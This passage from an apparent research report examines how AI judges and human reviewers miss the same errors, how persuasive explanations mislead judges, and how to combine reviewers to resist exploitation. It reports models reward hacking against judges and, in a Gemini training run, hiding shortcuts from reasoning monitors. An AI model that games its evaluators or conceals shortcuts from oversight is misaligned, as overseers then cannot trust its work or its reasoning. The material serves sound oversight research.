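Wen and colleagues did not give their models' answers to AI judges, so their results do not show how often people and AI judges miss the same errors. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports a smaller comparison. Two of its researchers and an AI judge, GPT-5-nano, each compared 200 answers from various stages of a training run with reference answers. The researchers agreed with each other on 78.0 percent of the pairs, and the AI judge agreed with them almost as often, on 75.5 and 75.0 percent. The pairs had no correct verdict, so the agreement could mean that all three recognised real improvements or that all three liked the same superficial features.

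People sometimes notice what an AI judge overlooks. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025), two people rated a model's responses to 100 harmful requests and gave consistently lower safety scores than an AI judge did. One reason was that the judge sometimes rated harmful answers as safer when they were neutrally worded, even if they clearly helped with the request.

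AI judges can agree very closely on biased content. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) compares GPT-4.1's rankings of four answers to each prompt with those of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. The rankings were only moderately similar overall, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.51. But where GPT-4.1 put a biased answer first and an unbiased one last, the other two judges agreed with it 99.8 and 99.4 percent of the time. The paper treats this as evidence that GPT-4.1's labels are reliable. The agreement also suggests that adding either judge would have changed almost none of those choices, though the biased answers may have been better in other respects.

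Training a model against several judges may not solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained to solve school mathematics problems using the combined scores of several evaluators. Its accuracy rose at first but fell with longer training, while the combined score kept rising. The same had happened with a single evaluator.

A simple model shows why. Suppose each reviewer's score for an answer is the answer's true quality, plus an error that all reviewers share, plus an error of the reviewer's own. A training process generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. If all three parts are independent and normally distributed, the best of 100 average scores is expected to be about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and each part contributes in proportion to its variance:

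expected contribution of a part = 2.51 × (variance of that part) / √(total variance)

Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, and the shared error and each reviewer's own error each have a variance of 0.5. Averaging over n reviewers reduces the variance of their individual errors to 0.5/n but leaves the variance of the shared error at 0.5.

| Reviewers | True quality of the chosen answer | Contribution of shared error | Contribution of individual errors |
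|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| Very many | 2.05 | 1.02 | 0 |

Adding reviewers leads to a better choice because their individual errors cancel out, but the chosen answer benefits slightly more from their shared error than with one reviewer. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for training. Adding reward models to a group brings the trained model closer to the best one possible if the group has no overall bias, but if the members share a bias, it only brings the trained model closer to one trained on that bias.

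As with false agreement, comparing the judges' scores does not detect this. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that the spread of scores reveals errors specific to individual judges but not errors they all share.

### Persuasive framing

A plausible explanation can make AI judges more lenient. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 AI judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer. Another model wrote explanations supporting the answers, whether they were right or wrong.

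| Explanation shown | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The explanations made the judges more likely to accept any answer, but did not clearly change their average ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′). Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points because the judges also accepted more right answers. If two average judges erred independently, both would accept 33 percent of wrong answers without an explanation and 49 percent with a plain one.

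Even when judges had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", they accepted it 36 to 39 percent of the time when it came with a plausible explanation, but only 10 percent of the time when it came with empty text in the same format. Explanations borrowed from unrelated questions made the judges stricter, so the effect depended on the explanation's content.

The persuasive arguments in this experiment used 41 techniques, and those that raters found more rhetorical were, on average, no more effective than ordinary, sensible-sounding ones. This may not hold for text that gets its authority from its source, like the false advice in a hospital's discharge summary.

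AI can also persuade people, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a person. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised agreement by 13.9 percentage points, elite debaters by 8.3 and ordinary people by 4.7. In a separate experiment, AI raised donations to a charity by 21.3 pence out of a possible pound, and professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence.

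AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than coached debaters. Participants hardly noticed whether the claims were true. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

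These participants were not reviewers, and nobody asked them to look for false claims. A moderator with instructions and a source to check might do much better. Most of the effect on attitudes had disappeared five to ten months later, but this would not help a reviewer who has to decide within minutes.

Cai and colleagues did not ask people to judge the same answers, so the two studies can't show whether the same framing leads people and models to miss the same faults. The studies do suggest that plausible supporting detail can sway both people and models. If so, adding a reviewer who sees the claim and the evidence but not the author's argument might help more than adding another who reads the whole text.

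### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

Selection can also hide the evidence that reviewers rely on. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can have people or other models check it for signs of trouble, such as shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests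 that the pressure caused the drop.

If the signs in the solutions reflect the true number of shortcuts, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. A person and an AI judge who read only the reasoning would both miss those 46, however different their skills. Someone who examined the solutions could still find some of them, as Google did.

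No person and AI judge reviewed the same solutions in this run, so the figures give neither a joint-miss rate nor a correlation between their errors. The figures measure what the model disclosed, not how well reviewers could recognise a shortcut when shown one. They also come from a single run, whose small size may limit how far the percentages apply to larger models.

Developers could try to find such pressures before they do much harm. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training.

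### Reviewers who differ, change or stay unknown

Selection works less well against reviewers with different weaknesses, because a change that satisfies one may alert the other. The earlier example with two specialities shows how much this can matter. The person missed 30 percent of coded slang and 90 percent of faults in long documents, while the model missed 95 and 45 percent. Assuming independent errors on each item, three possible pairs would miss:

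| Pair | Both miss slang | Both miss faults in long documents | Even mix of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 9% | 81% | 45% |
| Two models | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| A person and a model | 29% | 41% | 35% |

On an even mix of faults, the person and the model jointly miss 35 percent of the faulty items, while two people miss 45 percent. After selection shifts the faults towards those each pair catches least often, the person and the model miss 41 percent and the two people miss 81 percent. Choosing reviewers who differ therefore helps much more when authors adapt to them, although 41 percent is still a high miss rate.

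Keeping reviewer assignments secret can also help. If the organisation sends half the items to two people and half to two models, and authors can't tell which, either kind of fault gets past about 50 percent of the time. An author who knew the pair in advance could get a fault past 81 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the pair. But pairing one person with one model catches more faults than this secret assignment, even when authors know who will review their work. Secrecy also becomes less effective if authors can see which of their items pass. Replacing a reviewer has a similar benefit if the new one has different weaknesses.

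Experiments with AI judges partly support the argument. Cai and colleagues found that judges agreed poorly on which persuasive techniques worked best. Seeing explanations led two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, to reject more wrong answers, but made the other 12 more lenient. Luna also became more lenient on a second dataset.

Whether faults learned against one judge fool another also varies. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), faults that models had learned against two judges partly fooled a judge from a different family, but those learned against a third judge hardly did. The paper also cites an experiment by Zhou in which training raised the judge's pass rate, left accuracy flat and produced errors that judges from other families accepted too.

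*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that groups of reward models were harder to exploit by selecting high-scoring outputs when their members had differed since pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds of group did better than a single reward model, but some faults still got through because every member made similar errors.

The same study found that training a model to satisfy one reward model did not raise its score from another trained on the same data. An organisation could watch for such a gap by keeping one reviewer's verdicts away from authors and out of training. If the other reviewers' pass rates rise but this one's does not, the content may be improving only in appearance. But if this reviewer has the same weakness as the others, all the pass rates will rise together, as they would if the content were really improving.
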